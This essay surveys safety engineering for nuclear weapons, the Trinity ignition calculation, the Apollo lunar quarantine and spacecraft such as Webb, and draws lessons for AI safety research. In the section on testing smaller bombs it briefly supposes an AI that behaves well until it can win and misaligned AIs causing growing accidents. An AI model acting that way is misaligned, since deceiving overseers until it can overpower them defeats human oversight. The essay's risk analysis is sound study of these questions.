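In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill, Indiana, and caught fire with five nuclear weapons aboard. According to *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012), the original designers hadn't anticipated this combination of extreme cold and intense heat. An engineer could add that combination to the list of conditions a weapon must survive, but the next accident might involve a condition not on the list.

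### The 1968 requirements

Officials also had to decide how safe a weapon should be. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It suggested limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, agencies were calculating risk in incompatible ways. Some estimated the chance of an explosion assuming that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

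Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the wording on March 14, 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces his letter. Until a weapon receives the signal that begins the arming process, the probability that malfunctioning components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

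- one in a billion per weapon lifetime, in the normal conditions of storage and operation;
- one in a million per exposure or accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash.

These are the main Walske criteria. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, adds a third criterion from the same letter. After the signal, the chance of a premature detonation that endangers the delivery aircraft must not exceed one in a thousand.

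The one-in-a-million limit applies after an accident has already happened, so an air force can't meet it by crashing less often. In abnormal conditions, the weapon must remain safe but no longer has to work.

Walske set out a separate rule on one-point safety in April 1968. A normal nuclear detonation requires the explosives around the core to go off at several points at once, but a crash or fire would probably set them off at only one. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts must ensure this without relying on a safety device.

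### Why a clean record could not confirm them

If each accident independently has the same probability, *p*, of causing a nuclear explosion, the probability of *n* accidents without an explosion is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of *p* that the record doesn't rule out at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For large *n*, this upper bound is approximately 3/*n*.

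The official list has 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This gives an upper bound of about 9 percent on the probability that an accident causes one. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion, which would take three million years at the historical rate of about one a year. Confirming the requirement for normal conditions would take about three billion weapon lifetimes without a nuclear explosion.

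Even the 9 percent figure is too favorable, because the accidents weren't comparable. Some of the early ones involved bombs without their nuclear capsules inserted, which could not have produced a nuclear explosion. If all 1,200 weapons on the list of incidents that Eric Schlosser obtained were counted as independent trials instead, the bound would fall to one in 400, which is still 2,500 times too high.

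The weapons may have met the requirement anyway, or they may have missed it by a factor of tens of thousands.

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls it impossible to "test-in" safety, even though engineers could burn and crush weapons deliberately instead of waiting for accidents. The tests destroy expensive hardware, and the facilities to reproduce some accidents don't exist. More fundamentally, no number of tests can cover all the accidents that might happen. Wolfgang adds that confirming a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single component would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons.

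The same difficulty affects other technologies that people expect almost never to fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

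Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program that had become more reliable as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so removing each of the rarer faults that remain helps less. In one military command system, the average time to the next failure rose about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Better statistical models wouldn't help much, because there is too little evidence.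 An attempted repair can also introduce a new fault.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability only if the tests represent the conditions of use. Yudkowsky and Soares think tests of weaker AI can't meet this condition. Littlewood and Strigini still think it can be reasonable to require more safety than testing can demonstrate. For example, a critical aircraft system that fails once in a billion hours would have about a 10 percent chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

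### Safety from melting points

In 1968 Sandia created a nuclear safety department under Bill Stevens. Another Sandia engineer, Stan Spray, led a group that burned, baked and crushed weapon components. The group found that charred circuit boards began to conduct electricity, melted solder could flow back and reconnect a circuit, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. Testing was very useful here because a few tests could disprove a claim that melting solder always breaks the circuit, though proving a weapon safe might take millions.

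By 1972 the engineers had a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Isolation means enclosing the parts essential to detonation in a barrier that keeps out electricity and other energy. A complete barrier would make the weapon safe but unusable, so designers leave a path through it. A strong link, a rugged mechanical switch, blocks that path until someone deliberately arms the weapon.

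Incompatibility means that the strong link opens only in response to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. Plummer and Greenwood describe a "unique signal", a pattern that often consists of 24 events, each of which can be one of two kinds. If the pattern is wrong, most strong links lock and ignore any further signals. There are about 16.8 million possible sequences of that length, but stray currents are more likely to produce some than others. A simple repeating pattern would be a poor choice, so engineers check that the signal doesn't resemble anything likely to occur naturally. Weaver adds that the weapon doesn't store the signal, which arrives only when the aircraft or missile crew arms the weapon.

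The third principle is inoperability, which is needed because no barrier survives every fire. Designers make at least one essential part a weak link, which fails permanently before the barrier does, so the weapon can no longer work. For example, the capacitor that stores the energy to fire the detonators might be made from a material that melts at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the barrier and the weak link to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in a fire, where the ice cream melts before the padlock softens.

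Donnell calls the result "assured safety", meaning that the weapon should be safe in any accident, including those its designers didn't foresee. The designers don't need to predict how a fire will start or how long it will burn if they know which part will fail first. They can measure a part's melting point in a laboratory, and it will be the same in a crash.

Each strong link has to meet only part of the requirement. Engineers aim for a failure probability of one in a thousand per link. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the links fail independently, two in series give one in a million, and a third, for normal conditions, gives one in a billion.

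That proviso is important. If 1 percent of one link's failures came from a cause that also disables the other, the chance of both failing would be at least one in 100,000, ten times the limit. Designers therefore use different mechanisms for the two links, but Weaver concedes that independence gets harder to achieve as systems become more complex. Butler and Finelli similarly object to redundant software because experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

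The first designs also had flaws. Plummer and Greenwood report that the capacitor wasn't always close to the strong link it was supposed to protect, so a local hot spot could damage the strong link before the capacitor failed. Engineers later realized that some accidents might expose the detonator cables, giving electricity a way around the strong links, so they added a strong link at the detonator in the second generation. An independent group at Sandia, with separate funding and management, examined each new weapon for departures from the principles.

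Better physics calculations also revealed risks that the accident record had not. In the late 1980s, faster computers allowed scientists to model an accidental explosion in three dimensions rather than two. Scientists found that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than experts had believed.

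The new approach therefore made the weapons much safer without proving that they met Walske's numbers. The House committee's panel wrote in 1990 that it remained "physically impossible" to confirm such risks quantitatively for every contingency. The panel recommended finding the largest sources of danger and looking for technology to eliminate them.

### Peurifoy and the older weapons

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. After reading the accident reports, he concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". *Case study: reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, based partly on interviews with people involved, reports that he then required the new safety features in all new designs and urged his vice president, Glenn Fowler, to push for upgrades to weapons already in service.

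Sandia's other managers were unenthusiastic. Some argued that recommending upgrades would imply that the laboratory's earlier work had been imperfect. They expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually, and preferred to spend the money on research. In April 1974 Peurifoy and Fowler took the problem to a senior official at the Atomic Energy Commission, who was also unmoved. They then wrote a letter recommending that the government upgrade or retire many of its weapons. One official told them, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe." Peurifoy recalled that the letter caused "fireworks" in Washington because officials could no longer plausibly deny knowing about the problem.

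Spray began showing people the burned circuit boards in 1975. Stevens estimated that more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia saw these briefings over the next 15 years. Spray remembered his audiences as generally receptive, but the delays over budgets and procedures continued. Peurifoy and Stevens had more success with new weapons, because they could refuse to approve designs that lacked the safety features.

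In September 1980, a B-52 carrying 12 nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles. In 1988, an expert told a closed Senate hearing that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way.

Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a safety review in 1988. Moe recalled that he presented the report widely "and nothing much happened". The next spring, Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, and Peurifoy had half an hour to explain the problem to him. Glenn raised it with the energy secretary, who promised to discuss it with the defense secretary, Dick Cheney. The *Washington Post* published articles about it in the spring of 1990, with Peurifoy as a key source. That June, Cheney took the SRAM-A, a short-range missile, off the bombers on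 alert. It was the weapon that worried the engineers most, and people had been raising concerns about it since 1974.

Congress had also asked for an independent review. The panel, chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell, reported in December 1990 and largely supported Peurifoy. Twenty-two years after Walske's letter, only 52 percent of the stockpile had the enhanced safety system. The panel found no technical reason to delay fitting it to the rest any longer. It was concerned that serious problems "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended for so long.

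### Safety culture and the delay

The Drell panel was particularly impressed by the armed forces' "extreme care and high professionalism" in managing deployed weapons, so general carelessness is a poor explanation for the delay.

Some of the resistance to new safety features came from the always/never dilemma. In the late 1950s, for example, the Army objected to an additional switch, arguing that it would make warheads less reliable. Safer materials could also reduce a weapon's performance. The Navy's new Trident II missile used conventional explosives in its warheads, although a much less sensitive kind was available. The safer kind is heavier for the same energy, so the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, shorten the range by perhaps 10 percent, or accept smaller explosions. The panel called for an urgent review of this choice but did not recommend an outcome.

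Such trade-offs are a much weaker excuse for the SRAM-A. It made sense not to upgrade a weapon that was about to be retired, but replacements could take many years, and the old weapons stayed on alert in the meantime. No accidental nuclear explosion had happened, so officials could easily believe the existing precautions were good enough.

The panel also found that the committees reviewing weapon safety consisted mostly of people who worked for the military service that would use the weapon, so raising a problem could hurt their careers. The panel proposed "red teams" from outside the design group, which would search for overlooked dangers and could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, the weapon's supporters would have to show that it was safe, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

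A stronger safety culture could not by itself have produced the design. People in 1960 could have cared more about safety and still not known that charred fiberglass conducts electricity, though someone might have burned a circuit board sooner. Sandia's decision to create a separate safety department helped its engineers discover the problem. Once they had a solution, attitudes and incentives in the wider organization strongly influenced how long the older weapons stayed in service. Peurifoy, who spent about 17 years trying to shorten that time, later said he regretted not having been braver.

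The upgrades were still incomplete after he retired in 1991. Plummer and Greenwood wrote in 1998 that the oldest weapons still had no strong links that required a unique signal. The laboratories also stopped designing new weapons in the early 1990s. According to Weaver, much of their experience was gone by the mid-2000s, when engineers began modernizing a submarine-launched warhead, and the new team had to track down the reasons for earlier design choices.

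## The first atomic test and the Apollo quarantine: two hazards nobody had seen

Sandia's engineers could study wrecked bombers and burned circuit boards. The people preparing the first atomic test in July 1945 and the first Moon landing in July 1969 had no comparable evidence about their worst fears, which were that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and that astronauts would bring back a microbe that devastated life on Earth. Neither had ever happened, and there might have been no recovering from either. Physicists could calculate fairly well whether the atmosphere would ignite, but nobody could calculate what an unknown microbe would do, so NASA built a quarantine, which leaked.

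### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Edward Teller, a physicist who later helped design the hydrogen bomb, raised the first fear during the wartime bomb project. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took it to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. The fear was that an atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen nuclei fused. Atomic nuclei repel each other, but at very high temperatures they move so fast that some collide and fuse, which releases energy. If this energy heated the next layer of air enough to fuse its nitrogen too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

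A fire spreads only while it produces heat faster than it loses it, and the physicists compared gains and losses in the same way. In a 1991 interview that Scientific American later published, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who showed that ignition was impossible. The best-known version of the argument is the report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written a report in 1943, but it isn't clear whether their reasoning was exactly the same.

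LA-602 treats nitrogen as the main danger because oxygen and the other common gases in air are more stable. The three physicists' policy was to exaggerate the danger whenever they were uncertain. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so in their more pessimistic calculation the physicists assumed that every collision between two nuclei would cause a reaction and that each reaction would release a large amount of energy.

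The hot nuclei lose energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The physicists found that these losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

The margin by which energy losses exceeded gains narrowed as the air got hotter, which the report called disquieting. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were larger by only a modest factor. But to start a self-sustaining reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air tens of metres in radius to that temperature, and nobody was planning a bomb nearly big enough. A ball that large would also lose energy as escaping light collided with the hot electrons and carried off some of their energy. No self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", according to the report's summary, as quoted in Inside Science's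 *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

LA-602 ends less confidently than this suggests. The physicists could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they thought the shock and radioactive contamination from a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe. They considered further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

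Exaggerating every uncertain number in the same direction was a good method because several of the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. It would not have helped if the physicists had left out a reaction altogether. Teller thought the test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be. He told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that before the test they had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing then that a hydrogen bomb would be safe in this respect, so he had some reason to emphasize the contrast.

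### Compton's three in a million

Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project, remembered thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science. He is also supposed to have set a limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. In her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower, so work continued.

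There are good reasons to doubt this. LA-602 compares two rates of energy flow and never gives a probability. Losing energy twice as fast as it is gained does not mean a one in two chance of disaster. In his reply to a 1975 magazine article that revived the fear, Bethe rejected the idea that anyone had been gambling on such odds and maintained that ignition was impossible. Buck may have turned a safety margin into a probability, or Compton may have had a private limit that had little to do with Konopinski's calculations.

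If Compton did set that limit, it was not especially strict. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

Many of the scientists at the test treated the danger as a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, was startled by the size and duration of the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

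### The Castle Bravo miscalculation

Nuclear weapon designers made a serious mistake of the kind that exaggerated estimates don't prevent. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that the designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

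The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 and largely ignored lithium-7. But the intense bombardment of the explosion made the lithium-7 react too, and it contributed much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The designers understood the physics, worked in one of the most exact sciences, and knew how much was at stake, but their model was wrong because it left out a reaction. Los Alamos had also produced the atmospheric calculations in LA-602, which likewise depended on a list of reactions that somebody had to think of.

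In one way, the ignition problem left more room for error than predicting Castle Bravo's yield. The yield prediction had to be right to within a factor of two, whereas the physicists could rule out ignition just by showing that losses exceeded gains, after deliberately overstating the gains. They also checked less obvious possibilities, including reactions involving hydrogen in steam from the oceans. So the mistake in 1954 is a reason to distrust extreme confidence in this kind of calculation, but it doesn't mean that the earlier calculation was likely to be wrong.

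### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord and his co-authors used cases like this to make a general point about very small risks. Suppose scientists study a possible catastrophe and conclude that its probability is one in a billion. They have really estimated the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

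P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The vertical line means "given", so P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. The first term of the sum is the risk the scientists calculated, multiplied by the chance that they got it right. The second term is the risk that remains if they made a mistake.

For example, suppose the argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first half of the sum is almost exactly one in a billion. The second half is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

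If the scientists refined their estimate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Checking the argument, or finding a second, independent one, would help much more.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never bad enough to retract.

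The other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about one in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion, and the scientists' original figure would have been nearly right. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is absurd on other grounds can therefore accept the formula and still not worry.

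A real example is the safety work for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York. Before physicists turned it on, an influential study put the risk that it would create a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The study's argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed. Two researchers did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The study had reasoned partly from the fact that the Earth and stars had survived similar natural collisions, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless.

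One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. This is a good answer for pencils but less useful for a new technology, where people disagree about whether there is a plausible way for it to cause disaster.

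### Testing smaller bombs first

Steven Byrnes, in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, explains why starting with a small bomb and working up wouldn't protect against igniting the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might set the atmosphere on fire, tests at a tenth and then a fifth of that size would not tell you where the danger begins, because each test would pass until the one that killed everybody.

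Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and former physicist at an engineering firm, is answering people who expect gradual progress in AI to keep providing safe tests. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks test conditions would still differ from real ones even if progress were gradual.

Small tests can still be useful if people measure more than whether they survived. A small bomb lets physicists measure temperatures and check their theory, and LA-602 called for better measurements of how nitrogen reacts. Byrnes likewise recommends AI tests that produce large amounts of data to compare with a detailed theory of how the system works. Nobody has such a theory yet, and he admits he doesn't know what it would look like.

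The comparison is misleading if AI gives clearer warnings than the atmosphere would have. When a bomb is too small to ignite the atmosphere, the air it heats looks much the same whether or not a larger bomb would ignite it. Boaz Barak expects misaligned AIs to cause increasingly large accidents, and a series of these would give some evidence of where the threshold is. Byrnes's analogy is strongest for an AI that behaves well until it can win.

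### A plan to contain lunar microbes

The National Academy of Sciences warned NASA in 1960 that samples from the Moon could contaminate the Earth. Two years later, the astronomer Carl Sagan repeated the warning. Most scientists believed that the Moon was lifeless. Even Sagan thought harmful organisms there were very unlikely, but he argued that taking the risk would be irresponsible. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), NASA largely ignored the issue until senators and other government agencies insisted that it act. In 1964, NASA's engineers proposed a room for opening lunar samples, but they designed it only to keep the samples clean.

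George Mueller, the head of NASA's crewed flights, told Congress in March 1966 that the chance of bringing back something deadly was one in a hundred million. At another hearing later that year, he said biologists' best estimate was one in a billion. Carter notes the tenfold change and gives no reason for it. Nobody had records of infections from other worlds or a tested theory of lunar biology from which to derive either number. This is an extreme case of what Ord and his co-authors describe, because the chance that the experts were wrong about the Moon was far larger than either estimate.

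In August 1966, less than three years before the landing, Congress approved the money for a special laboratory in Houston. The plan was to keep everything from the Moon sealed off until scientists had tested it. A crane would lift the closed capsule, with the astronauts still inside, onto an aircraft carrier. They would move into a converted Airstream trailer for the trip to Houston, then stay in the laboratory until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar dust. Technicians there would expose plants, animals and tissue to crushed Moon rock and watch for disease. They would keep the air pressure inside lower than outside so that air would leak in instead of out.

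The safety devices in a nuclear weapon back each other up, so an accident has to defeat several of them. The stages of the quarantine did not work this way, because if a microbe had escaped into the Pacific before the astronauts reached the laboratory, no laboratory could have contained it.

### Opening the hatch at sea

NASA gave up the first stage of the plan early. According to the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), planners found in October 1966 that no American carrier had a crane rated to lift the occupied capsule in high seas. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, says that an attachment on the capsule was too weak and could have broken, dropping the crew into the sea. Either problem meant the astronauts would have to get out while the capsule floated in the ocean.

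A committee representing NASA, the National Academy of Sciences and the departments responsible for health, farming and wildlife oversaw the quarantine. It accepted the change because the capsule's air filters were supposed to remove any microbes during the three-day journey home, and the astronauts could put on special suits to contain their breath. The committee took little account of the lunar dust that the astronauts would inevitably bring into the capsule on their clothes and equipment.

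The committee raised the problem of dust in April 1968, but by then NASA was committed to its plan. NASA told the crew to vacuum the cabin on the way home. The committee also learned that the capsule would release air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. NASA considered a filter but decided that, at 30 pounds, it was too heavy. Engineers also objected to filtering the air after splashdown, because the cabin would become dangerously hot and stuffy within about ten minutes.

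NASA (1969) described the final procedure a month before the flight. A swimmer would open the hatch, pass in three isolation suits and close it again. The astronauts would put on the suits and climb into a raft, and the swimmer would disinfect them and the capsule. The hatch would be open for only a few minutes. Wolf Vishniac, the National Academy of Sciences' representative on the committee, thought opening the hatch at all made the rest of the quarantine pointless.

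NASA had reason to worry about the crew, because the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank after splashdown. But Mueller's own numbers were a poor justification for putting the crew first. About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969, so a one in a billion chance of killing everyone amounts to almost four expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance of losing three astronauts amounts to 0.03. The comparison is crude, because sealing the capsule would have removed only part of the risk from microbes and few people thought a lunar germ would kill everybody. Still, it is hard to see how those numbers could justify rejecting a 30-pound filter as too heavy.

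The written rules also put human life ahead of quarantine. If an astronaut developed a medical problem that the laboratory couldn't treat, staff would take him to a hospital. Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that a serious lunar infection would be that kind of problem. The rule would have protected the crew in most emergencies, but it would also have spread the kind of disease the quarantine was meant to contain.

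The committee had little power to insist on anything better. Under a 1967 agreement, the other agencies could take no action affecting the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee, including NASA, recommended it. According to a National Academies presentation, NASA regarded the committee as purely advisory. Vishniac complained that NASA was using the programme's "irresistible progress" to brush aside inconvenient restraints.

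### Certifying the laboratory

The laboratory was also in trouble. Geologists wanted clean rocks quickly, while biologists wanted them isolated and tested first. The physicist who managed the laboratory considered quarantine a waste of time, and he and the doctor in charge of the quarantine had almost stopped speaking. An inspection in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies. During a month-long rehearsal in March 1969, no part of the laboratory completed its work without a break in containment.

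On April 7, David Sencer, who headed both the committee and what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, wrote two letters to NASA. In one, he protested that the plan to open the hatch violated the whole idea of containment, but he accepted it for the first mission. In the other, he refused to certify the laboratory without drastic changes. Carter thinks Sencer did not want to be remembered as the man who stopped America from reaching the Moon by the end of the decade. *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions, reports that the director of the Houston center became uneasy and put one of his assistants in charge of preparing the laboratory and the procedures.

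John Hodge, who had led the inspection, suggested a realistic test. Technicians would release Q fever, an infectious but usually non-fatal disease, inside the laboratory and see whether it got out. Managers objected strongly, and the committee agreed that the test was too dangerous. That decision was sensible if people doubted that the laboratory could contain Q fever, but the same doubt would have applied to anything brought back from the Moon.

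NASA held another rehearsal in June. The National Research Council reports that technical staff thought it had gone as badly as the one in March, but the acting director declared it a success and certified the laboratory. An outside team had inspected the laboratory in late May, but nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes the team recommended. Staff signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before the astronauts splashed down.

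The March rehearsal had revealed the problems while they were still harmless, and NASA had about four months before the launch to fix them. It could have postponed the landing, but that might have meant missing President Kennedy's deadline, and few people in the programme believed there were any microbes to contain.

### Leaks that did no harm

Apollo 11 returned on July 24, 1969. On the Moon, dust had clung to the astronauts' spacesuits and got into their cabin, so they had already come into contact with anything living in it. When they took off their isolation suits aboard the carrier, they found seawater inside, which suggests the suits leaked.

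More leaks followed in the laboratory. A photo technician picked up a film magazine that had fallen onto the lunar surface and got black dust all over his hand. A week later a glove ruptured, and four days after that a sterilizing machine leaked. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, these last two accidents exposed six more people to lunar material. The laboratory also reported an overflowing drain and gas bubbling up through urinals and drinking fountains.

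Carter nevertheless concludes that the laboratory worked well, since the staff noticed the breaks in containment and quarantined the exposed workers. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material in all. The historian Dagomar Degroot disagrees with Carter's conclusion. In a 2023 study, he argues that the kinds of microbe that seemed most likely to live on the Moon would probably have infected the astronauts and escaped into the Pacific before the laboratory could contain them. The quarantine looked successful "only because it was not needed", he wrote, as quoted by IFLScience.

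Degroot has the stronger case. Carter mostly judges what happened inside the building, and his own account describes the open hatch and the leaking suits. Isolating a worker after a glove breaks helps only if someone notices the break. Nobody released a harmless test organism on the recovery ship to see where it went, so no one could tell directly whether the rest of the system worked.

The scientists found nothing dangerous in the rocks, and the astronauts stayed healthy. NASA relaxed the rules in response to this real evidence about the Moon. The crew of Apollo 12 wore ordinary flight suits and breathing masks instead of isolation suits. NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because that crew planned to bring back material from deeper underground, then ended the quarantine after that mission. The authorities later relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA similarly, but only after tests under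 containment, whereas lunar dust could have reached the ocean before testing of the rocks began.

The results showed almost nothing about how well the quarantine worked. A perfect laboratory and a useless one would have had the same record, because there were no lunar microbes to contain. If a microbe had made even one technician slightly ill, NASA would have had to find out how it escaped, but since that never happened, no one had to redesign anything.

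Staff should have worried more about the living bacteria that scientists found inside a camera from an uncrewed probe. Apollo 12 had brought the camera back after more than two years on the Moon, and the bacteria were of a species common in human mouths and throats. The scientists concluded that someone had breathed on the camera before launch, which would mean that microbes can survive on the Moon, contrary to what many people at NASA assumed. Others have since suggested that the bacteria came from the people examining the camera in Houston, which would mean that the laboratory could not reliably keep its own germs away from a sample.

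The question has become practical again because several countries hope to bring back samples from Mars, where life is more plausible than on the Moon. A 2026 study described by McGill University argues that no existing facility on Earth is guaranteed to contain an unknown organism after an accident, and proposes building a containment facility on the Moon.

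## Spacecraft that cannot be repaired after launch

The planners of the lunar quarantine didn't know what, if anything, they were trying to contain. Engineers who build spacecraft know much more about the dangers ahead, but they can rarely touch the hardware after launch. People on both sides of the argument about AI therefore use spacecraft as an example. Carlsmith cited the Moon landing to show that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, while Harms compared aligning superhuman AI to a single attempt at deflecting an asteroid.

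Some very complicated spacecraft have worked perfectly on their first use, while others have failed because of elementary mistakes. The successes depended on engineers understanding their machines in great detail, and AI researchers don't yet understand their models that well.

### Preparing for the Sun's atmosphere

Before he moved into AI safety, Steven Byrnes worked alongside people building guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design work on other projects and doesn't claim to be an expert on this kind of engineering, but he saw how his colleagues did it. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes their method.

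Engineers start with exact requirements. A sensor might have to report a quantity every few milliseconds, with noise and drift within stated limits. They also list the conditions it must survive, such as temperatures, vibrations and, for a weapon, enemy attempts to disrupt it.

Next they build a model that predicts the whole device's performance from the properties of its parts, including how likely each part is to fail and what would happen if it did. They use the model to find where the device needs a backup and which parts should be stronger than the mission requires.

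Engineers then use tests to check the model. By measuring how every part of a device moves when it is shaken, they can compare hundreds of numbers with their predictions, rather than learning only whether that device survives. If it survives but a bracket bends twice as far as predicted, the model is missing something. The engineers need to find out what, even though the device passed, because it might matter more in space.

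Builders also check the finished software against its specification, and the specification against what the mission needs. Outsiders look for weaknesses, and the team studies faults and near misses. Byrnes writes that even then, nobody really counts on a device until it has passed realistic full-scale tests and the results have matched the predictions.

The Parker Solar Probe team could heat and irradiate their sensor on the ground, but they couldn't test it in the Sun's corona before launch. It had to work when it got there, and it did. Byrnes gives this as an example of a careful team succeeding on the first realistic attempt. He doesn't say how many careful teams have failed, so the example shows only that success is possible.

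Parker also approached the Sun in stages. Its first close pass, in November 2018, was about 15 million miles from the Sun, and it first came within 4 million miles in December 2024. Engineers couldn't replace a faulty part, but they could compare each pass with their predictions before the next, hotter one.

### Webb's 344 single points of failure

The James Webb Space Telescope was too big for its rocket, so NASA had to launch it folded. It operates about a million miles from Earth, and astronauts can't visit it as they did the Hubble telescope. Some 20,000 people worked on the project over almost two decades, according to *The James Webb telescope had 344 ‘single point failures’ before launch* (Shapiro, 2022).

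A single-point failure is a part or step that has no backup and can ruin the mission if it fails. Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, said the James Webb Space Telescope had about three times as many as a Mars landing. Many Worlds' *The Many Ways The James Webb Space Telescope Could Fail* (2021) says he expected to be on edge for about three weeks while the telescope unfolded, whereas a Mars landing takes seven minutes.

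*Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers from NASA and its contractor Northrop Grumman, confirms the figure of 344. Many of these items were in the sunshield, five thin layers the size of a tennis court that keep the telescope cold. During launch, 107 pins held the folded layers in place. To release each pin, an electric current had to break a fuse wire that held back a spring. That spring then freed a nut, and a second spring pushed the pin out. The whole telescope had 178 release devices of this general kind. The sunshield's design left no room for backups.

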